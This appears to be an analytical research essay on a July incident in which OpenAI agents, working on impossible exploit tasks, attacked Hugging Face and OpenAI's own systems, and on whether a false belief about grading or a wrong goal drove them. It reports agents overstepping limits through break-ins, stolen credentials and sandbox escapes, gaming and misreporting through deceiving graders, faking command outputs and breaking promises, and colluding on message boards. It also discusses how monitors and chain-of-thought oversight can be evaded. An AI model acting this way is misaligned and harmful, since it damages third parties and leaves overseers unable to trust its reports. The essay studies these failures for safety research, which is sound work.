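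The research model behind most of the July attack raises the same problem. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating and break-ins, so a model that learned to cheat had partly learned what it was rewarded for. To that extent, the fault was in the reward, and this was not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. But OpenAI had also fixed most of the reward hacks it noticed, so the feedback on cheating was mixed. The first break-in during training also came before any reward for break-ins, so such rewards cannot explain it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one system, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly from it.

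The agents' collaboration comes closer to the strict definition. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, which lets an agent split its task among helpers. In that setting, helping another agent usually helps the user too. OpenAI believes the agents' use of improvised message boards grew out of this training. In July, the agents had separate tasks and were supposed to work alone, so helping each other no longer served the people running the test. But the feedback was not entirely correct, because training had also reinforced some of the improvised communication.

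The definition is harder to apply to impossible tasks because it requires the model to be capable of achieving the intended goal. No agent could get the flag through a flaw that did not allow it. But if OpenAI's intended goal was for agents to attempt the task within the rules and give up if that failed, every agent could have done that.

### Why behavior alone cannot decide

The CoinRun agent is usually described as wanting to reach the right-hand end of the level. We can also describe it as having the right goal, which is to get the 10 points, and a false belief that the game awards them at the right-hand end. This belief fit everything that happened in training but became false when the researchers moved the coin. On this description, the agent runs past the coin because it takes the coin for scenery.

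Langosco and colleagues tested two possible goals, moving right and moving toward the wall at the end of the level, and their results supported moving right. But no arrangement of coins and walls can show whether the agent wants to go right or expects to find points there, because both descriptions predict the same moves in every level.

Looking inside the agent helps only a little in telling a false belief from a wrong goal. The agent was trained with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with a certain location. The critic's wrong prediction resembles a false belief, and the actor's tendency resembles a goal. But after training, the actor chooses moves without using the critic, so correcting the prediction would not change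 what the agent does.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They were interested in AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and includes all the person's biases, limitations and false beliefs. An observer who sees the behavior π has to find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

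For any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations would not help.

The July agents' behavior, for example, fits at least three combinations:

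- The agents wanted to pass and planned well, but they wrongly believed in a transcript check.
- The agents wanted to break into Hugging Face and made no mistake.
- The agents wanted to leave Hugging Face alone, but their planner always did the opposite of what they wanted.

The last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not exclude it if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. Some empty explanations, such as an agent that wants to do exactly what it does, are even shorter than the sensible one. An observer therefore needs assumptions that do not come from the observations.

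People make such assumptions all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which suggests that we share many of these assumptions. Their result means that a list of what the agents did in the July attack is not enough to determine what they wanted, though some accounts of the attack can still be better than others.

Shah and colleagues' definition has the same problem because it relies on behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it thought was part of its exercise, but left the company alone in replays where a single note from the operator told it the truth. It was therefore capable of the intended behavior, but its actions in the attack fit the goal of breaking into the company. If its training feedback was correct, the attack would count as goal misgeneralization, even though the model may simply have been mistaken.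 The label does not indicate whether a correction would prevent the harm.

### What a correction test would show

A correction test distinguishes the two by telling the agent the truth about its scoring. An agent that did the harm only because of a false belief should then stop, since the harm no longer serves its purpose, while one that has learned to value the harmful act itself should continue.

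An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to such a test. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following, was penalized repeatedly, and did far worse than if it had moved at random.

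This agent received its past rewards as part of its input, so it had the information it needed to tell that following its partner no longer earned reward. It kept following anyway, as we would expect if it had learned following as a goal. But following had always worked in training, so the agent may never have learned to treat penalties as a sign that it should stop.

Researchers can correct a language model's belief in plain words, which makes misunderstanding less likely, but they can still misread the result. If the agent keeps causing harm, it may not have believed the correction, so researchers should also ask it how it expects the grader to work. If the agent stops, the correction may have changed more than the belief. An agent might take "nobody will read your transcript" as permission to cheat, or take a comment about Hugging Face as an order to leave it alone.

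Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to a correction test, because the agent's response is more behavior. That response would also fit an agent that wanted to attack Hugging Face until it heard how the grader worked, and then wanted something else. To rule this out, we have to assume that a fact about the scoring changes the agent's beliefs but not its goals. This assumption is reasonable for most agents, but the test cannot prove it.

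What the agent does after the correction is informative too. Suppose researchers tell an ExploitGym agent with an impossible task and a computed flag that its grader only compares flags. Different motives then predict different behavior:

| What drives the agent | What it does after the correction |
|---|---|
| Wanting to pass | Submits the computed flag and stops |
| Taking its instructions as absolute | Keeps looking for a way to exploit the specified flaw |
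| A habit of breaking into systems | Keeps breaking into systems, even with a passing answer |
| Wanting to do the task as intended | Reports that the specified flaw cannot yield the flag |

If an agent wants to pass, correcting its false belief about how it is scored would remove its reason to attack Hugging Face, but it would still cheat because it would still have the wrong goal.

### Did the agents follow their instructions too hard?

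On the most charitable reading, the July agents were too obedient. Their instructions were to hack a program through one particular flaw, and OpenAI had trained most of them to be highly persistent. If the task is impossible, an agent that treats such an instruction as absolute will search more and more widely for an exploit that works.

The early record gives this reading some support. METR found that agents trying to produce valid solutions dominated the main message board in its first hours. PHASEONE[big] also gave out a few early assignments to find legitimate ways to exploit its target. Some of the agents that later searched Hugging Face for solutions may still have been trying to follow their instructions.

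But obedience cannot explain why the agents worked on faking flag captures. Their instructions required them to use the specified flaw, and a false record of having used it would have satisfied a grader but not the instructions. The agents also recognized that Hugging Face was outside their task, so they did not think their instructions covered the attack.

### Were they seeking reward?

The agents' treatment of the computed flag is the best evidence that they were seeking reward. They had the correct answer, but many considered it nearly worthless because they expected the grader to reject it. They tried to deceive the grader but made little effort to deceive people. Some wanted to interfere with the grading program itself, which is a kind of reward tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that reward tampering can be seen as a form of goal misgeneralization.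 Højmark and colleagues had shown that an OpenAI model's beliefs about its grader can change what it does.

The main problem with this reading is that the agents did so much for each other. An agent that cared only about its own score would be expected to use the others' discoveries and contribute as little as possible. METR did not notice any agents doing this, and found only a few explicit trades. One agent reasoned that it might be unfair to keep a vulnerability to itself when others had their own tasks and deadlines. Another decided to do some work partly because it was intellectually interesting.

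Some agents also held back for reasons unrelated to the score. One found email credentials on a machine the agents had broken into, and asked the message board for permission to email a dataset's owner and request access. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first did not send the email. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials. These scruples were rare and inconsistent, but an agent that cared only about passing would not have had them.

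A defender of the reward-seeking reading could reply that many agents thought their own runs had already failed, so they had little to lose by helping others. The agents might also have cared about the scores of all the copies working on the test. That would change whose score they were pursuing, but the false belief would still matter, because an agent that wanted its peers to pass would have had little use for the grader's code if it had known that their computed flags were enough.

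### Were they acting on habits from training?

Reward hacking alone does not show that a model aims at reward. If a model scored well in training by writing the expected test answers directly into its code, it will do so more often, even if it never thinks about the score.

A model whose goal was reward would leave a task unfinished if doing so earned the reward and finishing it did not. Most cheating does not show that a model has this goal, because the model has only found an unintended way to produce work that scores well. Written reasoning does not settle the question either, because a model that writes "to get a higher score" may just mean "to do well", may be imitating texts about AI, or may want the score as a means to something else.

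*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that such training gives a model both habits and goals. The model would want to succeed at the task in front of it, repeat the kinds of actions that helped it succeed before, and gain capabilities that make it more successful in general. On this view, the July agents were a little too eager to succeed.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how a useful step can become a goal. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent usually still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. Agents that had earned rewards by breaking into systems might likewise collect access they don't need. Most of the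 agents in METR's sample expressed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.

Habits explain why the agents were ready to break into systems better than they explain why the agents set out to deceive the grader. The agents used a paper to work out what a judge would look for, then compared plans by whether they would get past the judge. An agent can't reason this way without some beliefs about its grader.

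The argument from habits is also weaker for language models than for programs that learn a game from scratch. A language model has already learned about rewards and graders from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so the training can reinforce thoughts about them and make aiming at a score a habit too.

Whether the agents wanted a pass for its own sake, as a sign of success or as something to share with their peers, they looked for the grader's code because they wrongly believed a correct flag would not be enough. But an agent that broke into systems purely out of habit, or that insisted on a working exploit because its instructions required one, could have gone to Hugging Face even if it had known how the grader worked.

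## Can transcripts and experiments tell a false belief from a wrong goal?

The July transcripts are good evidence that OpenAI's agents believed there was a transcript check. They are weaker evidence that this belief caused the attack, because they cannot show what the same agents would have done without the belief. To learn that, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the behavior changes. Højmark and colleagues did this with an earlier OpenAI model, and their method suggests a way to test whether the belief caused the July attack.

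### Who read the transcripts

Most of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Three people could not have read them in six days, so METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. The copies' reports came to well over a thousand pages.

METR caught several of Sol's mistakes. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third case matters more for judging beliefs. An agent had proposed a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another copy to review the case, it wrote that the summary may have made the behavior sound too concerning. It gave the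 reason that the change had been approved on the message board and, for all the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved it too.

A reader that makes excuses like that mistakes deliberate deception for honest error, so it will find too many false beliefs and too few wrong goals. METR did not notice Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

The results also depended on what METR counted. Using a strict definition, it estimated that a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the grader, gave about 50%.

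Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI let METR publish only thirty, to protect intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the parts it was unsure it had understood. Paraphrasing is a particular problem for judging beliefs because it can erase the difference between "the scorer may reject this" and "the scorer will reject this".

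### Why the stated belief is credible

Evidence that the agents held this belief comes from their messages to each other as well as from Sol's summaries. METR had a separate record of those messages, in which the agents described the strict scorer. An agent that wanted help getting past the scorer had no obvious reason to describe it falsely.

The agents also had little reason to fake their reasoning, since they seemed to think the grader would not see it. METR looked for agents planning to manipulate their own chains of thought and found none.

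The agents' behavior matched what they wrote, even when this put them at a disadvantage. Some avoided looking at their own computed flags, and others abandoned runs they considered poisoned. An agent that secretly expected a computed flag to pass would have had little reason to do either.

None of this shows how much the belief contributed to the attack. To find out, we would want to compare agents with the same kind of task and a computed flag but different beliefs about the grader. If agents that expected no check had attacked Hugging Face just as often, the belief would explain very little. METR's main set of transcripts includes only agents that used the message board, where the belief was widespread, so it allows few such comparisons. Any agents in it that doubted the belief might also have differed in other ways, such as having less budget left.

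METR's count of motives has the same limitation. Most of the 100 agents gave several reasons for joining, and the count does not show how many would have joined without their interest in the grader.

### Falsified tool records

About 7% of METR's transcripts contain faked command results, which is another reason for caution. The true share is probably higher, because METR's search missed at least one known case.

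The first widely shared method let an agent add invented text before a command's real output. By July 11, agents could replace the output completely. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST", but that command had never run. Later that morning, an agent found a way to pause the program that handled its commands and put a fake version in its place.

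OpenAI stated that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the transcripts it supplied to METR, which contained the fake results. METR guessed that a scoring model, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like these. OpenAI may have meant a separate set of logs, or that no agent managed to erase earlier entries, and METR found no case of such erasure either. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the difference.

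The faked results obscure what the agents did more than what they believed. An agent had to set up each fake with commands that remained in its transcript, and the fakes METR found were obvious tests that agents discussed in their reasoning. A monitor that saw only a command and its output could be fooled more easily. METR found no extensive or subtle faking, but warns that better fakes would have been harder to find.

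Some of the record is missing because an agent could lose its recent memory, and that part of its transcript, when its machine crashed and restarted. One agent later found messages on the board that it did not remember writing. If an agent changed its mind about the grader during such a gap, the transcript would not show when or why.

### What the reasoning leaves out

Even a complete and honest transcript can be hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warned that a single o3 chain of thought can fit several incompatible explanations. A model tries out ideas as it writes, drops some and returns to others, so the last reason it gives before acting may have had no effect on the action.

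In the July transcripts, an agent might write that the grader will reject its flag, that its peers need help and that Hugging Face may hold a solution, and then join the attack. We can't tell from this which of the three reasons were necessary for it to join.

Models also act on beliefs they do not write down. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3 on tasks designed to reveal interest in the grader. The models wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final action at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they aimed their final action at the grader without having written about it.

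According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was affecting its behavior.

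The problem seems to be growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to. The July agents wrote a great deal, but investigators of a later incident may have much less to read.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

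Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, give copies of one model different beliefs about its grader and measure how differently the copies behave. They do this to avoid relying on what the model writes.

The simplest way to tell a false belief from a wrong goal would be to state in the prompt what the grader rewards, but models respond to such statements unpredictably. When a prompt asked a late version of o3 for an odd number but also said that the grader rewarded even ones, the model gave an even number. GPT-5.5 took a similar conflict over coding style for a test and did what the user wanted. It may have done so out of loyalty to the user, or because it guessed that the real grader would reward loyalty.

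The researchers therefore put the belief into the model through further training, in four steps:

1. They write a description of an invented world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing code.
2. A language model breaks the description into facts and expands these into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents state what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the trained model cannot simply copy the behavior.
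3. They produce a matching set of documents in which another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. One copy of the model trains on both sets. A second copy trains on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Both copies do the same tasks, which mention neither preference, and the researchers count how often each copy makes the choice in question.

The second authority is necessary because models treat one authority's wishes as a clue to another's. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Likewise, a model told only what its grader rewards might assume that users want the same thing and comply for their sake. When the documents describe the grader and users as wanting conflicting things, the model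 has to choose which to satisfy.

Let R(G, not D) be how often a copy makes a choice when it has learned that the grader wants it and the other authority does not. Let R(D, not G) be the rate when the preferences are swapped. The result is the gap between them:

R(G, not D) − R(D, not G)

A positive gap means the grader's supposed wishes have more influence than the other authority's. For most of their results, the researchers compare odds instead of subtracting percentages, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

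### What the copies did

The researchers first used choices with no right answer, such as whether to build a list in one line or with a loop. They tested four checkpoints of o3, versions saved at different points in training. Over training, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and relative to EU law. The gaps in influence among the other three changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents, all the gaps should have grown.

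They then applied the same method to honesty, using the task that a model can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a difference in odds of about 68 times. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the odds only about doubled.

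In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls from the documents that OpenAI's leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It considers admitting that it cannot do the task. It then reasons that the grader runs tests, which would fail, so it makes the promise and breaks it. In a second task, where the model could falsify a report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

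Finally, the researchers compared two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tests by editing the test files with the original versions of those models, using the choice between one-line lists and loops. Redwood's training made both models more sensitive to the grader's supposed preference between the two styles, although the documents never mentioned editing tests.

| Model | Choice | Training between the two measurements | Gap before | Gap after |
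|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Breaking a promise | Reinforcement learning to improve abilities | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights | Style of code | Rewards for editing tests | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights | Style of code | Rewards for editing tests | 2 points | 15 points |

### What the gap reveals about goals

The two copies of the late o3 checkpoint broke the promise at different rates, so most of the broken promises depended on what the model believed about its grader. If the model had learned to value finishing tasks for its own sake, whatever the grader wanted, both copies should have broken the promise about equally often. A transcript of one copy could not have shown this dependence, because it would have contained only one of the two beliefs.

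The experiment also shows that a good result can depend on a belief. The copy that kept its promise in 91% of runs came from the same checkpoint as the copy that nearly always broke it. The first copy may have been honest mainly because it expected honesty to be rewarded.

A large gap therefore suggests a combination of the two explanations, in which the model has a goal its developers did not intend, its grader's approval, and its beliefs about the grader determine how it pursues that goal. If the July agents were like this, correcting their belief would have changed their behavior but not their goal. The gap does not show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also cannot fully rule out that the documents changed the model's goal, because behavior alone cannot establish whether they did.

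A small gap is harder to interpret. Scoring well may not be one of the model's goals, or the documents may not have changed the beliefs it acts on. The researchers needed many attempts to get the method to work, and some models that could repeat the planted facts when asked did not use them in their tasks. For a new model, the researchers could not be sure which explanation was right.

The researchers tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the authority each copy was trained to please. But in three of the four sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think they trained that copy too weakly to overcome the original model's leaning. That explanation is plausible, but the test was still only partly successful.

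### How far the results apply to July

The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% figure does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

It is also unclear how closely the July research model resembled these checkpoints. METR understood that the July model was not "helpful-only" (lacking the usual training to refuse harmful requests), but OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from METR's report.

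The tasks were mostly short, while many July agents worked for days. Højmark and colleagues suspect that models recall planted beliefs less reliably in complicated settings. Their evidence that sensitivity to the grader grows over training comes from one training run of one model.

The documents may also have changed more than the belief they were meant to plant. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than the checkpoint did without the documents. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. That shared effect doesn't explain the gap between the two copies.

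### A correction test for the July attack

The attack calls for a simpler experiment, because the belief that researchers would need to plant is true. They would give agents impossible ExploitGym tasks and a way to compute the flag, as in July, and tell some of them how the grader works. At least four versions would be needed:

| What the agent learns | What this version is for |
|---|---|
| Only what the July agents could read | Shows how often agents attack without a correction |
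| A judge will read its transcript, and one really does | Shows whether any clear statement about grading changes behavior |
| The grader only compares flags | Tests the correction |
| The grader only compares flags, but the rule against other methods still applies | Shows whether agents take the correction as permission to cheat |

If a false belief drove the attack, agents in the first two versions should attack about equally often, and agents in the last two much less often. If agents attack equally often in all four, they probably had a reason to break in that did not depend on the grader.

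The researchers could check whether the agents believed the correction by pausing a run, copying it and questioning the copy, so that the questions do not influence the original.

An agent that is told the truth may still suspect a trick, as GPT-5.5 did, so showing it the truth should work better. For example, the researchers could let each agent submit a computed flag for a practice task and see it pass. No agent on the July message board reported seeing a computed flag pass. Some agents might take the demonstration as permission too, so the reminder of the rule would still matter.

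Researchers should record break-ins separately from cases where an agent submits a flag it computed, which is cheating but harms nobody outside the test. They should also note whether an agent already had a passing answer when it broke in. The experiments would have to run in a sealed copy of the internet, and some agents would probably notice. Claude Mythos 5 often did severe harm in a simulated exercise while saying that its surroundings were not real, so the rates measured in these experiments might not carry over to real systems.

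The researchers would need many separate message boards for each version of the experiment, because agents on a shared board copy each other. A board with hundreds of agents is therefore closer to one observation than to hundreds. If 30% of agents attacked without the correction and 10% with it, about 60 independent runs of each version would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

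### Experiments that come close

In Vaid's experiment, a true statement about grading probably led more agents to cheat, which shows why the fourth version of the test is needed. The cheating was confined to the programming task, so the result does not show whether such a statement would prevent attacks on outside systems.

In its replays, Anthropic also gave models true information, but about their surroundings. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to a direct note from the operator but hardly at all to evidence that the company was real, so a correction may have to address the exact point the agent is wrong about.

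Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that an AI that cares only about reward would probably be noticeable at first, through experiments called "honest tests". A correction test should work well on such an AI, since it has every reason to change course when it learns what is rewarded. The essay adds that training could also produce related motives, such as wanting to be deployed regardless of reward. An AI with that motive might keep hiding its cheating after learning that the grader does not read transcripts, because the people who decide whether to deploy it might still read them. The July agents made little effort to deceive people, which is some evidence that they didn't have this motive.

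### The missing model

The best subject for the test is the research model that carried out most of the attack, but OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". According to its technical report, OpenAI moved this family of models to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations, began changing the encryption keys and blocked ExploitGym from running. These precautions are sensible for a model that had broken into two companies' systems, but they leave OpenAI as the only organization that could run the test.

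OpenAI could do so, because its rules allow it to reactivate models for particular purposes, with restricted network access and monitoring. The test it built after the attack has so far compared harnesses and system prompts. It could also compare agents that differ only in the information they have about the grading.

Newer models are a poor substitute. METR publicly reported on August 26 that OpenAI never implemented the check, and models trained on later text may have learned this. In that case, even the uncorrected agents would not hold the false belief. Researchers could avoid this problem by creating a new benchmark and publishing a description that differs from the grader they actually use.

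GPT-5.6 Sol is the most practical model to test for now. Roughly 35 of the attackers ran on it, it is publicly available, and OpenAI gave METR access to a version without the filters that block hacking. In a sealed environment, OpenAI could restart each of those attackers' transcripts many times from just before the agent joined the attack, with and without a true statement about the grader. This would show whether agents that had been about to attack Hugging Face still did so once they were told that their computed flags would pass. It would not show what the research model would have done, and each run would start after the agents on the board had already come to believe in the check.

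## Does a more accurate picture of the world reduce such harm or increase it?

OpenAI's agents would probably have left Hugging Face alone if they had known that nothing would check how they got their flags. But a more accurate picture can also increase harm. An agent that learns its grader is stricter than it thought gains a reason to attack the grader, and an agent that understands a weak grader can cheat with little effort and little risk of being caught.

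### When it pays to look for a way past a check

A small model with invented numbers, meant only as an illustration, shows when each of these happens. An agent has an answer it obtained illegitimately, such as a computed flag. It estimates a probability q that there is a check that would reject this answer. If it looks for a way past the check, it finds one with probability s, but the effort and risk of looking reduce its payoff by c. A pass is worth 1 and a fail is worth 0.

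Looking before it submits raises the agent's chance of passing by q × s, so looking pays when

q × s > c

Suppose that q is 0.95, s is 0.05 and c is 0.01. The agent is almost sure there is a check and expects to beat it only one time in 20. Looking is still worthwhile, because q × s is 0.0475, almost five times c.

| What the agent believes | q | s | c | Gain from looking (q × s − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
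| There is probably a check | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0375 |
| There is no check | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| There is certainly a check | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

With these values of s and c, looking is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.2, so a warning that reduced the agent's confidence from 95% to 50% would not change what it does.

Correcting the agent's belief removes its motive to look only if the real grading is laxer than it feared. If the check is real, the correction raises q, the probability the agent assigns to a check, from 0.95 to 1, which gives it slightly more reason to look. An agent that thought a check only 10% likely would have submitted its answer at once, and telling it about a real check would give it a motive to look.

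### How much the agent minds the harm

So far the agent cares only about passing. Let m be how bad it considers the harm that looking would do to other people, measured on the same scale as a pass. Looking now pays only when

q × s > c + m

Since q can't be more than 1, the left side can't be more than s. If m is above 0.04 in the example, looking is never worth it, whatever the agent believes about its grader. An agent with that much concern for Hugging Face would have stayed away even if it were certain a judge would read its transcript.

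Greater ability makes this harder to achieve, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a way past a check, and with less effort. If s rises to 0.5 and c falls to 0.001, looking is worthwhile as soon as the agent thinks a check is more than 0.2% likely. The value of m would then have to be about 0.5, instead of 0.04, to prevent the search whatever the agent believes. If m is 1, so that the agent minds the harm as much as it values the pass, no increase in ability makes looking worthwhile.

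That limit holds only when a single pass is at stake, but the July agents were looking for a method that would help everyone on the message board. Suppose an agent has the original s and c, and values a pass by each of 200 other agents at a tenth of its own. A method that works for all 201 agents is then worth 21 of its own passes, and m must be above 1.04 to rule out the search. Concern for other agents can therefore outweigh a fair amount of concern for outsiders.

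### Knowing that a check exists and knowing how it works

In the model, learning how a check works can be worth far more to an agent than learning whether it exists. If the agent in the first example learned for certain whether the check exists, it could skip looking in the 5% of cases where there is none, a gain of 0.0005. If it learned how the check works and this raised s from 0.05 to 0.5, it would gain about 0.43, more than 800 times as much.

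This may be one reason the July agents put more effort into finding the grader's code than into finding out whether a transcript check existed. Confirming that the check existed had little value to the agents, though from OpenAI and Hugging Face's point of view it would have been the most useful thing they could have learned.

The calculation also shows that trying to get a more accurate picture can itself cause harm. An agent might break into a system to learn how its grader works if it cares about the grader, knows little about it and can reach systems that might hold the answer. An agent that already knows how the grader works, or doesn't care about it, has no reason to break in.

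### Harm that better knowledge would prevent

An agent can be right about the check but wrong about where to look for a way past it. The true value of s at Hugging Face was 0, whether or not the check was real.

Better knowledge of their surroundings would also stop some agents from mistaking real systems for tests, as Anthropic's models did. An agent that minds doing harm is deterred only to the extent that it thinks someone could be hurt. Suppose m is 0.06 when the agent is sure the target is real. Together with the cost of 0.01, that is enough to stop it. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the target is simulated, the expected harm falls to 0.03, and an agent that is sure of the check will attack. An accurate picture would stop this agent from attacking, but it would make no difference to an agent whose m is 0.

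Agents could also become better at judging what they hear from each other. OpenAI plans to extend its training on work between agents so that agents are harder to mislead through unverified channels. Such training might have led some agents on the July message board to ask how anyone knew the scorer was strict.

### Harm that better knowledge would cause

The most likely downside of a more accurate picture is quieter cheating, such as submitting a computed flag and stopping there. This does almost no harm to others, so even an agent with a large m might do it, unless it also minds misleading the people who run the test.

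Better knowledge would also help agents deceive more effectively. The July agents tried to fool a grader that was not reading their transcripts, and they described their plans openly in reasoning that METR's investigators later read. An agent with a more accurate picture would have known that the automatic grader was no threat but that its own written reasoning might expose it.

OpenAI now relies more on that reasoning. It says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is based on agents that wrote freely about what they were doing, so it may not hold for agents that know about the monitor and adapt to it.

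There are signs that models are getting better at evading monitoring. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, and recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did. Because the models were told to escape, the results show what they can do but not how often they would choose to do it. In the technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

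### Do capable agents take control of their reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent would try to take control of whatever provides its reward.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the theory that its reward depends on the number on the box and the theory that its reward depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera.

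The reward does come through the camera, so the experiment supports the second theory. The agent then has a reason to control what the camera sees and to stop people from interfering. It can always make that control a little more secure, so Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect it to keep taking resources to do so, with catastrophic results for people.

In this argument, an agent that falsely believed the number on the box determined its reward would try to improve the world, as its designers wanted. It becomes dangerous when it learns how its reward actually works. The July agents were in the reverse position, since learning the truth about their grader would have removed their main reason to attack.

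The argument holds only if the agent is at least as good as people at coming up with theories about its surroundings and plans sensibly about what is worth learning. The agent must also have no strong built-in preference for the theory its designers had in mind, and the experiment must require few resources.

The July agents partly fit this description. They had theories about their grader and tested them, even though an agent could lose its own run by doing so. But they never reached the last step, which is discovering what really determines their reward.

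The most common objection, made by Alex Turner in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), is that a trained model need not want reward. Turner argues that reward is a signal that changes a model during training by strengthening whatever thoughts led to high scores. A model that scored well by thinking about how to fix programs might come to care about fixing programs. It could understand its grader perfectly and have no interest in controlling it, much as a person can understand how a drug produces pleasure and not want to take it.

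If Turner is right, accurate beliefs about the grader are dangerous only in agents that have learned to care about the grader. Some have, including the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested, which changed its behavior a great deal depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. But Claude Opus 5.5 kept reporting a faulty test after seeing that a cheat had passed. The evidence therefore doesn't show that accurate beliefs reduce harm in all capable agents, or that they increase it in all of them.

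Another reply is that today's agents have little use for lasting control. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe an agent that expects to keep receiving rewards, and they suggest limiting how far ahead an agent plans as one way to avoid the problem. By contrast, an ExploitGym agent's run ends when it submits an answer. But this reply has a weakness, because in July agents with nothing more to gain for themselves left programs behind to help later agents.

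Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's agent also cares only about its reward, so its m is 0 in the model above. The argument gives developers a strong reason not to build such an agent, but it is less informative about an agent that also has other concerns.

### Agents that reached the grading code

On July 19, six days after Hugging Face locked out the last agents, other OpenAI agents found part of what the earlier ones had been looking for. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a later OpenAI account in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

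Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents* reports that OpenAI has outlined two incidents from that day. According to the company's technical report, agents in one incident noticed that the version of Linux beneath their sandbox had a recently published flaw. They found and adapted a public exploit for it and took control of the underlying machine, from which they could move to others.

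The agents in the other incident ran on a different internal model. They found key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software-installation service, and used them to make themselves administrators without having to repeat the earlier agents' break-in. They also set up connections that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

OpenAI's timeline for that day does not mention the grading code, but it does cover what agents did over the next few hours:

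| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that security tool |
| 16:50 | An agent gains full control of the target machine in its own task |
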